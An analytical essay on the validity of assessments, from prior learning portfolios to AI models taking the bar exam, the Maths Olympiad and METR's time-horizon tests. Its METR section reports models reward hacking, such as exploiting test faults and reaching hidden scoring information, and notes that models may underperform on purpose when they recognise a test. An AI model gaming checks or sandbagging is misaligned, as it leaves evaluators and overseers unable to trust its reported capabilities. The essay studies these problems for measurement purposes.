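Dana's result may also depend on who reads her portfolio. There is little evidence on this, and much of it comes from Tova Stenlund, a psychologist at Umeå University in Sweden. *PLA Validity and Reliability*, a collection of her abstracts, includes a review of research published from 1990 to 2007. More of that research was theoretical than empirical.

In 2013 Stenlund published measurements of how consistently assessors judged prior learning in one higher education scheme. Assessors agreed with their own earlier judgements better than they agreed with each other, and the level of agreement depended on which aspect of prior learning they were judging. Her thesis, *As valid as it can be?*, concludes that reliability was lacking, especially between assessors.

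Stenlund reported both the percentage of agreement and Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. The correction matters when assessors approve most claims. Two assessors who each approved 80% of claims at random would agree on 68% of them on average (0.8² + 0.2²). If two real assessors with the same approval rates agreed on 84%, their kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

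The pattern Stenlund found suggests that each assessor has a fairly stable standard but that these standards differ. Such differences would be easier to fix than the problem Kane described in bedside medical exams, where students' performance itself changed from case to case. Assessors could mark the same few portfolios, discuss where they disagreed and agree on what counts as enough evidence. Stenlund's results may not carry over to American teachers who judge portfolios for course credit. A college that never has a second person read any of its portfolios cannot find out how large the problem is in its own programme.

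Stenlund also examined about 600 applications to vocational teacher training in Sweden from people seeking admission and credit based on prior learning. She concluded that the assessment practice needed to improve before the resulting decisions could be considered valid and trustworthy.

### Completion rates at 72 institutions

Supporters of prior learning assessment tend to cite graduation rates. *The PLA Boost*, a study by CAEL and the Western Interstate Commission for Higher Education (WICHE), used records from 72 colleges. The colleges had volunteered, and each had to have offered at least two kinds of prior learning assessment since 2011. The researchers tracked students from their enrollment in the 2011–12 academic year to the end of 2018.

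The main analysis covers about 232,000 students aged 25 or over at the 69 colleges with sufficiently detailed records. About 11% of these students (24,512) earned credit for prior learning through exams, military training, portfolios or other methods. Of those who earned such credit, 49% completed a degree or certificate, compared with 27% of those who did not.

The researchers used propensity score matching to make the comparison fairer. They estimated each student's probability of earning prior learning credit from characteristics such as gender, race, transfer credits, first-semester grades, subject and college. They then matched each student who had the credit with one or two who did not but whose estimated probability was within 0.01 of theirs. This removed some large differences. For example, 68% of the students with credit were men, compared with 36% of those without it before matching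 and 69% after.

The gap in completion fell from 22 percentage points to 17. It was 30 points when the researchers left out students whose only prior learning credit came from military training. The report describes these figures as increases of 17% and 30% in the likelihood of completion, but they are differences between completion rates and should be given in percentage points.

In their technical appendix, Klein-Collins and colleagues decline to make a causal claim. They had no measure of students' motivation, previous work or experience with advisers. They also warn that prior learning credit may have affected some matching variables, such as first-semester grades, and that this probably makes the estimate too high. One college supplied 62.9% of the students with credit in the matched comparison, so the overall estimate depends heavily on that college.

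Timing is probably another source of bias. Students could earn the credit at any point in the seven and a half years, and someone who dropped out after one term had little time to prepare a portfolio. Klein-Collins and colleagues mention that some colleges promote CLEP to students who need only a few more credits to graduate. Those students earned the credit because they had stayed in college, and matching on first-semester characteristics does not correct for that.

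The results by number of credits also suggest that much of the gap reflects which students earn the credit. In a separate regression analysis, students with six credits or fewer (about two courses) had a completion rate 16 points higher than similar students with none. For students with 60 credits or more, the difference was only 25 points. It is hard to see why the first two courses would raise completion so much more than the next eighteen. The 5.7-point gain at the CLEP passing score comes from different students, but it is a more believable estimate of the effect of a few credits.

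As with CLEP, higher completion rates do not show that assessors judged the learning correctly, because credit can shorten a degree whether or not the student deserved it. The study also left out unsuccessful assessments, so it could not compare approved candidates with refused ones. It did not compare grades in the next course either, unlike Feng and Wyatt's study of CLEP.

Completion rates also varied widely between methods of earning credit. In the table, the row for each method includes only students who used that method alone.

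| Source of credit | Students | Average credits earned | Completed a degree or certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | 676 | 13.2 | 80% |
| Standardised exams, such as CLEP | 3,771 | 8.9 | 78% |
| Exams set by the college | 324 | 5.8 | 74% |
| Certifications and licences | 1,307 | 15.9 | 72% |
| Employer and other outside training | 702 | 17.4 | 65% |
| Military training | 15,372 | 14.9 | 35% |
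| No prior learning credit | 208,110 | None | 27% |

Students with portfolio credit completed at the highest rate, but this is weak evidence that portfolios are the most accurate method. Students with military credit earned slightly more credits on average, yet finished at less than half the rate. Klein-Collins and colleagues suggest that many veterans enrolled after mass discharges with little guidance on where or what to study, and that some of their credits may not have counted towards their degrees. Military credit typically requires no test or written work, because colleges grant it on ACE's recommendation for the training. Portfolio candidates have to collect documents and write about them, often while working, and people who manage this are probably more likely than most to finish a degree anyway.

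## AI systems sitting human examinations

A self-taught student who sits a college's examination is human, so her strengths and weaknesses probably resemble those of other students. AI developers have given their models the same kinds of examinations and published the scores as evidence of ability. In the best-known case, OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, in March 2023 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam. Tech Brew (2024) traces the claim to OpenAI's technical report, which placed GPT-4 "around the top 10% of test-takers".

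The Uniform Bar Examination, which many US states use to license lawyers, takes twelve hours. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two longer tasks based on documents supplied in the exam. The most common passing score is 270. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. (ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gives the total as 297.) Researchers from Stanford and Casetext, a legal technology company, ran and graded the test without the involvement of any bar examiner.

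### The comparison group behind the 90th percentile

OpenAI's report gave sources for its percentiles on other exams but none for the bar exam, and the body that writes the bar exam does not publish percentiles. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for a possible source. The researchers who ran the test had mentioned, in a footnote, a percentile chart from a recent sitting. Martínez found that a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

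Martínez estimated GPT-4's bar exam percentile against several groups of test-takers. The choice of group matters because the same score ranks much higher in February than in July. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of 710 candidates were repeating it. The median score in the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

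| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The drop from 62 to 45 in the first column is simple arithmetic. On Martínez's estimates, 31% of first-time candidates score below 270. GPT-4 outscored 62 of every 100 first-time candidates, but 31 of those 62 had failed. It therefore outscored 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. (His abstract gives 48%, which is his estimate for a score of 300.)

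The figures for first-time candidates are less certain than those for July because Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal curve and inferred their spread partly from New York's pass rate. GPT-4's rank at the 15th percentile for essays is probably too low, because he removed everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, and some of those people pass by doing well on the multiple-choice half.

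The right comparison group for GPT-4's bar exam score depends on the claim. Showing that GPT-4 would pass does not require a percentile, but showing that it writes as well as a lawyer requires comparing it with people who became lawyers. Even then, a high percentile means less than it would on a college admissions test, because bar candidates gain nothing by scoring far above the passing mark.

### Doubts about the score itself

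These percentiles depend on GPT-4's score of 298 being correct. Martínez reran the multiple-choice half fifty times, and GPT-4 answered 75.6% of questions correctly on average, against 75.7% in the original test. He had more doubts about the written half. Bar examiners use a detailed marking guide for each question and practise on 30 sample essays until their grades agree. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays had co-written the paper reporting the result, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. They compared its answers with good answers published by Maryland, which does not disclose the scores those answers received. Independent lawyers later graded blinded samples and gave equal or higher scores, but they probably had no marking guide or training either.

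These flaws affect GPT-4's rank more than whether it passed. It would still have reached 270 with a written score of 112, which is lower than the scores of about 95% of first-time candidates. But if the graders were too generous by only nine points, its written percentile among first-time candidates falls from 42 to 24, because many candidates score close to the average.

The prompt also changed the result. When Martínez simply asked GPT-4 to answer each question, it got 70.9% right. With instructions tailored to the bar exam and several worked examples, it got 79.5%. Those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time candidates on the multiple-choice half. The percentile therefore describes GPT-4 with a particular prompt.

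Martínez considered the essays closer to legal practice than the multiple-choice questions, and cited other research in which GPT-4 did worse than average on law school exams. These results concern a model from 2023 and cannot show how well later models do legal work, which has to be tested separately and directly. Lawyers had nonetheless begun to use such tools, and by April 2024 Tech Brew was reporting a push to use language models for legal research and some high-profile mistakes.

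### Measurement invariance

Better grading and a fairer comparison group would correct the score, but a correct score may still mean something different for a model than for a person. A test has what psychometricians call measurement invariance across two groups if people with the same ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, P(answer | ability, group) = P(answer | ability). Without invariance, equal scores need not reflect equal ability. Testers usually check for it between groups of people, for example by comparing native speakers of the exam's language with people who are still learning it but are equally good at mathematics.

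Suppose a bar exam has 100 questions, of which 60 mainly require recalling a rule and 40 require applying rules to messy facts. A typical candidate who scores 75 gets 45 recall questions and 30 application questions right, because law students learn rules largely by applying them. A model trained on an enormous amount of legal text might get 57 and 18 right, also scoring 75. An employer who interprets the score as usual will expect the model to get 75% of application questions right, but it will get only 45%. This can happen even if the exam was graded correctly and has predicted the performance of human lawyers well for decades.

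Martínez also points out that people take the bar exam without books, whereas GPT-4 absorbed so much text in training that it effectively takes an open-book exam.

GPT-4 scored at the 79th percentile of first-time candidates on the multiple-choice half and at the 42nd on the written half. How unusual this gap would be in a person depends on how closely scores on the two halves are correlated. If the correlation is 0.7, about one in seven people with GPT-4's multiple-choice score would do as badly or worse on the written half, compared with fewer than one in fifty if it is 0.9. Because there are also doubts about the grading, the gap is weak evidence that the exam works differently for models.

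OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 80 percentile points higher than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on the bar exam but no higher on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test. A person who had improved that much at legal essays would probably have improved at other essays too. Martínez takes the mismatch as a sign that the graders scored GPT-4's bar essays too high. Another possible explanation is that people who are good at legal writing tend to be good at general writing, but this isn't true of GPT-4. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

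Telling the two explanations apart would require an account of how abilities are related in models, like those psychologists have for people. The Wechsler intelligence scale, for instance, treats mental arithmetic as an indicator of working memory and matrix puzzles as an indicator of fluid reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues use this scheme to illustrate what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, but warn that it may not carry over to AI. They write that efforts to evaluate AI validly lack an explicit network for AI abilities.

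### Grading at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, avoids some of the bar exam's weaknesses. Contestants attempt six problems over two days, each requiring a full proof and worth seven points. If a developer publishes its model's proofs, any competent mathematician can check them, regardless of who graded them first.

In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that Google's result had been "officially graded and certified by IMO coordinators and experts". Dawn (2025) reports that Google also quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as confirming the score.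 OpenAI chose former Olympiad medallists as its graders and announced the score itself. In ISO/IEC terms, OpenAI's announcement was a declaration, while Google could cite a third party.

It is unclear how closely the official grading resembled the grading of students. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a post by one of the people who settle students' marks, describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to grade proofs on the spot. Coordinators normally use confidential marking schemes and discuss difficult cases to keep the marks consistent. The post does not name the companies, so it does not directly contradict Hassabis. It adds that no formal rules governed AI participation, and that students' marks are published even when they score zero on a problem. A company whose model did badly could choose not to publish the result.

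Both companies published their proofs. Readers who commented on the post checked several of them and thought they would earn full marks, so the choice of graders probably made little difference to the scores. The organisers could vouch for the proofs, but the conditions under which the models worked are harder to check. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods". It could not confirm how much computing power the companies used, whether people helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

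Riehl mainly objects that developers often have a model write many solutions, grade them itself and submit the best one. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten, and can recognise a correct proof, will solve it about 96% of the time given thirty attempts (1 − 0.9³⁰). This may not matter to a buyer who can afford thirty attempts, but it makes the comparison with students unfair, because they cannot submit the best of thirty independent attempts.

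Human help can matter even more. Riehl reports that five commercial models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced no completely correct solutions in a parallel contest run by MathArena.ai. Commenters on the coordinator's post mention a paper in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the first five problems, but with hints such as an instruction to use induction.

### The perfect scores of 2026

At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in Shanghai, seven of the 666 students achieved the maximum score of 42. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), said their models had done the same. Xiaohongshu said that companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit, and that the IMO's organisers graded its model's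 solutions. *Premieră mondială* (2026), in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, says the organisers graded both companies' entries.

The IMO does not appear to have publicly confirmed either score as of early October 2026, so the evidence for both is still mainly the companies' own statements. In 2025, by contrast, Google could quote the IMO's president by name.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) adds that, according to Xiaohongshu, the rules prohibited people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing between solutions. This would rule out the kind of help Gemini received in 2025, but a system could still generate many solutions and choose one itself. Neither company had disclosed enough for outsiders to compare computing power or numbers of attempts.

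Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to four other models, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and reported that all four scored 42. According to Jurnalul, AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the answers. A grader built on one of the competing companies' models is not independent, and nobody can rely on these scores until mathematicians have read the proofs.

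The minutes of a July 2025 committee meeting at the informatics olympiad (IOI, 2025) mention an "immense backlash" over AI companies at the IMO, with a lack of transparency among the main concerns. A newer contest, the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), wrote rules for AI entrants in advance. Its *Rules & Format* covers the procedures, the evaluation method and the publication of results. Its *AI Model Track* sets a fee of €25,000 for each model beyond a free allowance, with a larger allowance for sponsors, and lets participating organisations nominate a representative to the jury, subject to approval. Clear rules make the results easier to interpret, but an examiner that takes money and jurors from the companies it examines may not be impartial.

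### From Olympiad scores to general reasoning

An Olympiad score, even when graded perfectly, measures performance on only six problems. Salaudeen and colleagues use the inference from solving Olympiad problems to reasoning ability as a running example. They first ask whether a claim is about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, or a criterion, which testers can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), which is based on the same framework, reduces the method to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

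The framework by Salaudeen and colleagues has five kinds of validity: content, criterion, construct, external and consequential. Messick treated all of these as parts of construct validity, but Salaudeen and colleagues keep them separate because different claims need different evidence. A claim about general reasoning needs evidence for all five.

Content validity is the degree to which a test covers everything in the claim it is used to support. Six proofs are a reasonable sample of Olympiad mathematics. General reasoning also includes common sense, adapting to new circumstances and monitoring one's own thinking, and an Olympiad score provides little evidence about these.

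Criterion validity is the degree to which scores agree with an accepted measure or predict later results. An Olympiad medal may be a good sign of a person's future ability. Terence Tao and Kevin Buzzard, two gold medallists whom Riehl quotes, both became prominent mathematicians. But Buzzard recalls that when he arrived at Cambridge with his medal, he was "in no position to help" the research mathematicians there. His medal indicated what he might do after years of study. A model does not go on to university after the contest, so it may not develop in the same way.

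Asharq Al-Awsat mentions a study in which advanced models tried 25 unpublished research problems and all scored below 10%. Newer models may do much better, but the result suggests that competition scores can greatly overstate research ability. Scores of 42 also create a statistical problem that Salaudeen and colleagues call restricted range. If six systems all have the same score, that score cannot predict which of them will be better at anything else.

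Construct validity has three parts in this framework. Structural validity requires the test to reflect the component skills of reasoning, which nobody has mapped for models. Convergent validity requires scores to rise and fall with other measures of reasoning. Discriminant validity requires scores to be distinct from measures of other abilities, such as memory. New problems help separate reasoning from memory, although a model may still have seen close variants in training. For this reason, one commenter on the coordinator's post was slightly suspicious of Google's neat solution to the first problem of 2025.

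External validity is roughly what Kane calls extrapolation. According to Riehl, some AI models entered in 2025 wrote their proofs in Lean, a program that checks proofs automatically. Organisers or developers had to rewrite the questions for those models, which then took days to solve them. A good score under those conditions is weak evidence that the model could solve a problem in ordinary English within a few hours.

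Consequential validity concerns the effects of using a test. Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether emphasizing Olympiad problems could lead developers to neglect other reasoning skills. Cizek would keep this question separate from the question of what the scores mean.

The biggest weakness in the claim that an Olympiad score shows general reasoning is that the contest tests only mathematics. Better graders, more problems or a published count of attempts would make the score more reliable, but would not fix this.

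### Narrower claims from the same scores

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a score may support a narrow claim even when it does not support a broader one. In their example, success on Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, because they consider the techniques similar. This inference still needs checking, since Riehl recalls setting aside calculus and linear algebra in high school to prepare for Olympiad-style problems, which suggests that the two require somewhat different preparation. Testers could give several models a few hundred textbook questions and see whether the ones with higher Olympiad scores do better. If they do, the Olympiad score is useful for predicting textbook performance, even if nobody agrees on what mathematical reasoning is.

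Exams can also measure progress from one model to the next. Martínez estimated that GPT-3.5 scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates on the bar exam and GPT-4 at about the 62nd. OpenAI had put them at about the 10th and 90th percentiles. Martínez still called the improvement impressive. The comparison does not depend on whether either model would make a good lawyer, but it does require grading both to the same standard, which is easier to guarantee for multiple-choice questions than for essays.

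The claim that GPT-4 could correctly answer about three-quarters of official multiple-choice bar questions has the best support, because Martínez independently obtained almost the same figure. But answering such questions is not what most clients need from a lawyer. A firm that wants a model to draft contracts could test it on that job by mixing its drafts with those of junior lawyers and asking a partner to grade them all without knowing who wrote which. This would take more work than looking up a bar exam score.

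## METR's time-horizon tests

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, gives AI systems pieces of work and reports the results in human working time. This is meant to make the results easier to relate to a job than, for example, a bar exam score, which an employer has to interpret to judge whether someone can draft contracts. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR sets no passing mark, so a time horizon is a measurement and not a certificate. Many readers still treat it as a certificate because "this model can do a day's work" sounds like something an employer could act on.

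### From human working time to a horizon

METR (2026) describes, in a March post on its statistical assumptions, a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Marcus describes one task in *The latest AI scaling graph*. It requires a program that processes payments from different time zones and in different currencies without duplicating any. The specification is 3,000 words long, and the recorded human time is 23 hours and 37 minutes.

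METR gets most of the human times by paying people to attempt the tasks. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system and try to finish as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow times than an ordinary average does. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four hours, the task counts as two hours long (√(1 × 4)), while an ordinary average would be two and a half. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

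The testers then connect the model to a harness and adjust the set-up on a small set of practice tasks, so that software faults don't hold the model back. On the main suite, they run the model several times per task (six on the results page, typically eight in the March post), with limits on time and on how much text it can process. Software marks each run as pass or fail. METR can compare models because the tasks and scoring stay fixed and it uses only a few harnesses.

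Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂h − log₂t))

Here, t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length has the same effect on the odds of success, whether from one hour to two or from eight to sixteen.

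### An example from December 2025

In December 2025, for example, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These figures come from the original task suite, which METR has since replaced twice, so they are not a guide to current models.

Those two numbers determine β. At a success rate of 80%, the bracket equals ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes log₂(289/27), or about 3.42, doublings, so β is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41. Each doubling of task length therefore divides the odds of success by e^0.41, or about 1.5. A sixteen-hour task is 1.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, so the odds are about two to one against success, a success rate of about one in three.

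| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. On this curve, a model with a horizon of nearly five hours would fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks but finish some tasks that take a person a week. Extending the curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

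A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who plans to use a model for one recurring job therefore learns little from the horizon about how it will do on that job. A few trial runs would show whether the model consistently succeeds or fails at it.

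A five-hour horizon also does not mean that the system works for five hours, because METR says AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task has to be one connected piece of work, such as debugging a system where each fix exposes another fault. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks.

### Errors in the human times

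The human completion times behind METR's scale come from a rather small group of people. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* examines HCAST, the set that supplied 97 of the original 170 tasks. METR recruited the 140 engineers for HCAST mainly through its staff's professional contacts and used 286 successful attempts, about three per task. Witkin considers this sample far too small to represent software engineers in general.

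He also objects that METR paid people by the hour, which rewards slow work. But the payment scheme he describes also includes bonuses that encourage speed. Suppose an engineer earns $80 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average. Finishing it earns a bonus of half the hourly rate for those four hours, or $160, and finishing faster than everyone else earns another $320. Working an extra hour earns $80 but puts the $320 at risk. An engineer with no hope of being fastest has less reason to hurry, so Witkin's objection still has some force, but the direction of the error isn't obvious.

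*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated how much such errors matter. METR's calculation treats each human time as exact, and including the uncertainty in those times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Taking account of people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because the slowest people are often the ones who never finish. If all the human times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes could then be anywhere between about two and eleven hours.

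The growth rate was much more stable, with doubling times changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too short by the same factor of 2.3, two models with measured horizons of one and two hours really have horizons of 2.3 and 4.6 hours, and the second is still one doubling ahead. ErnestScribbler notes one bias that could change the trend: METR may have had its strongest engineers on the hardest tasks. Human times for the longest tasks would then be too short by a larger factor than the rest, and recent models would have improved faster than the chart shows. Testing this would require data that METR holds.

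Marcus objects to using human time as a measure of difficulty at all. Some tasks that are slow for people do take computers almost no time, such as multiplying two twenty-digit numbers, which takes several minutes by hand. But models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, which wouldn't happen if human time had nothing to do with difficulty for models.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty mostly did rise evenly, but it barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. His method also predicted results better than the standard curve.

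In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024). Most of that tenfold rise lies in Fithian's flat region, so it may have taken less improvement than the rise from 40 minutes to GPT-5's three hours. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots beside the horizons, especially as test suites grow to include longer tasks.

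### Running out of difficult tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. By early 2026 the best models were solving some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in February, but Lee reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

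The gradual slope of the curve explains much of this noise. A model that succeeds on half of sixteen-hour tasks has a horizon of sixteen hours. If it succeeded on 60% of them instead, its odds of success would be 1.5 to 1 and, with the slope from the earlier example, its horizon would be 32 hours. METR (2026) counted 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the expanded suite it announced in January. Ten percent of 31 is about three, so lucky successes or faults on three tasks could double the measured horizon. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks and used estimates for the others.

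The announcement also says that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the suite. In Kane's terms, both are problems of generalisation. More long tasks would help, but someone has to design each one, and timing it means paying several professionals to work on it for days, even though some of them will fail. In May 2026 METR put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

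### Runs that exploited the test

Software can mark thousands of runs cheaply, but it gives credit to any run that satisfies its checks. Some models pass by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. METR calls this cheating, and AI researchers also call it reward hacking. It is an example of what Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness. METR uses keyword searches, language models and manual searches to find suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before deciding how to score them.

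OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that automatic scoring first gave GPT-5.4 a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. METR's reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, about half the original figure.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, the review could not settle the matter. In its June report, which OpenAI had the right to review before publication, METR (2026) said it had detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In some runs the model got at information about the scoring that the test was meant to hide. METR gave three estimates:

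| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If time horizons double every four months, the gap between the first and last estimates represents about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

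In a hypothetical test, a model attempts a twenty-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if the testers count cheating as failure, 40% if they exclude those runs, and 70% if they count them as successes. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly in those runs, although nobody observed this. Excluding the runs assumes that it would have succeeded honestly as often in them as in the others, although it may cheat precisely when it is stuck. Counting them as successes measures its ability to get past the scorer, which may interest a security team but is a different construct from the ability to do the task.

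Excluding runs also removes evidence where METR already has the least. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left no data on several informative long tasks. The remaining data could rule out so little that the upper limit on the model's time horizon was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure is most sensible for a buyer, who wants the work done within the rules. It is less safe when a low score is meant to show that a model is not dangerous, because a model that cheated may have been able to succeed honestly. METR noted that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so better instructions might recover some of the evidence lost to cheating. Reviewers can miss cheating, which would leave even the strict estimate too high. A score can also be too low, since a model may recognise that it is being tested and underperform on purpose.

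METR did judge that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This judgment comes closer to certification than a time horizon does, because it compares the model with a stated standard. But to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, METR relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities. METR's overall judgment may well be correct, but the independent test contributed less to it than a reader might expect from a third-party report.

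### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published a revised test, whose results supersede the earlier figures. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

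*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report puts the doubling time for time horizons at roughly 3.6 months, whereas METR's first dataset gave about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Horizons would grow about tenfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with a little more than threefold at the older one.

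These figures are secondhand, from two news outlets, and "about a working week" is imprecise. If it is a 50% horizon, like METR's usual headline figure, the model would still fail half the tasks of that length. If its success rate fell with task length as steeply as in the Claude Opus 4.5 example, it would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of less than four hours. Human completion times also become less certain as tasks get longer. Where METR relies on an estimate that a task takes forty hours, an estimator who usually gives twice the true time will double the horizon.

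ErnestScribbler's result suggests that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves. But the doubling time would also change if estimators exaggerated the length of long tasks more than short ones. Horizons would then appear to grow faster as models reached the part of the suite where METR had estimated most of the task times.

In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the evaluations. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

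The first result is hard to interpret without the success rate for people, though it looks very bad. Many of a researcher's own ideas for evaluations probably turn out to be useless too, and a demanding panel might reject nearly everything a competent newcomer proposed. The comparison on philosophical arguments is easier to use because it includes people, but someone must decide the correct score for an argument, and experts may disagree. METR's software tasks avoid this problem because a program can check the answers.

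That convenience may also make the software tasks unrepresentative. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for those that work. This is easiest when software can check the answers, as with code and mathematics. METR chose its original tasks for the same reason, so they resemble the training problems more than most office work does. Even if no test items have leaked, a model may do better on such tasks than on work whose quality takes a person weeks to judge. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

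### From scored tasks to ordinary work

METR's human times come from engineers who have no knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to what a new employee or a freelancer would need. Someone who has maintained the same program for years might finish much faster, and METR therefore thinks its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs on the job. It does not claim that a system with an eight-hour horizon can do a professional's full day of work.

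METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differed. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A buyer in accounting or logistics can therefore take some encouragement from the trend, but cannot apply the number of hours to their own field.

Even within software, METR's own research shows that AI systems perform worse under more realistic conditions. In the original study, they did worse on tasks METR called messier. When METR later scored results as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, performance dropped substantially. A program can pass every automated test and still be badly documented or hard for colleagues to change, problems an employer would have to pay someone to fix.

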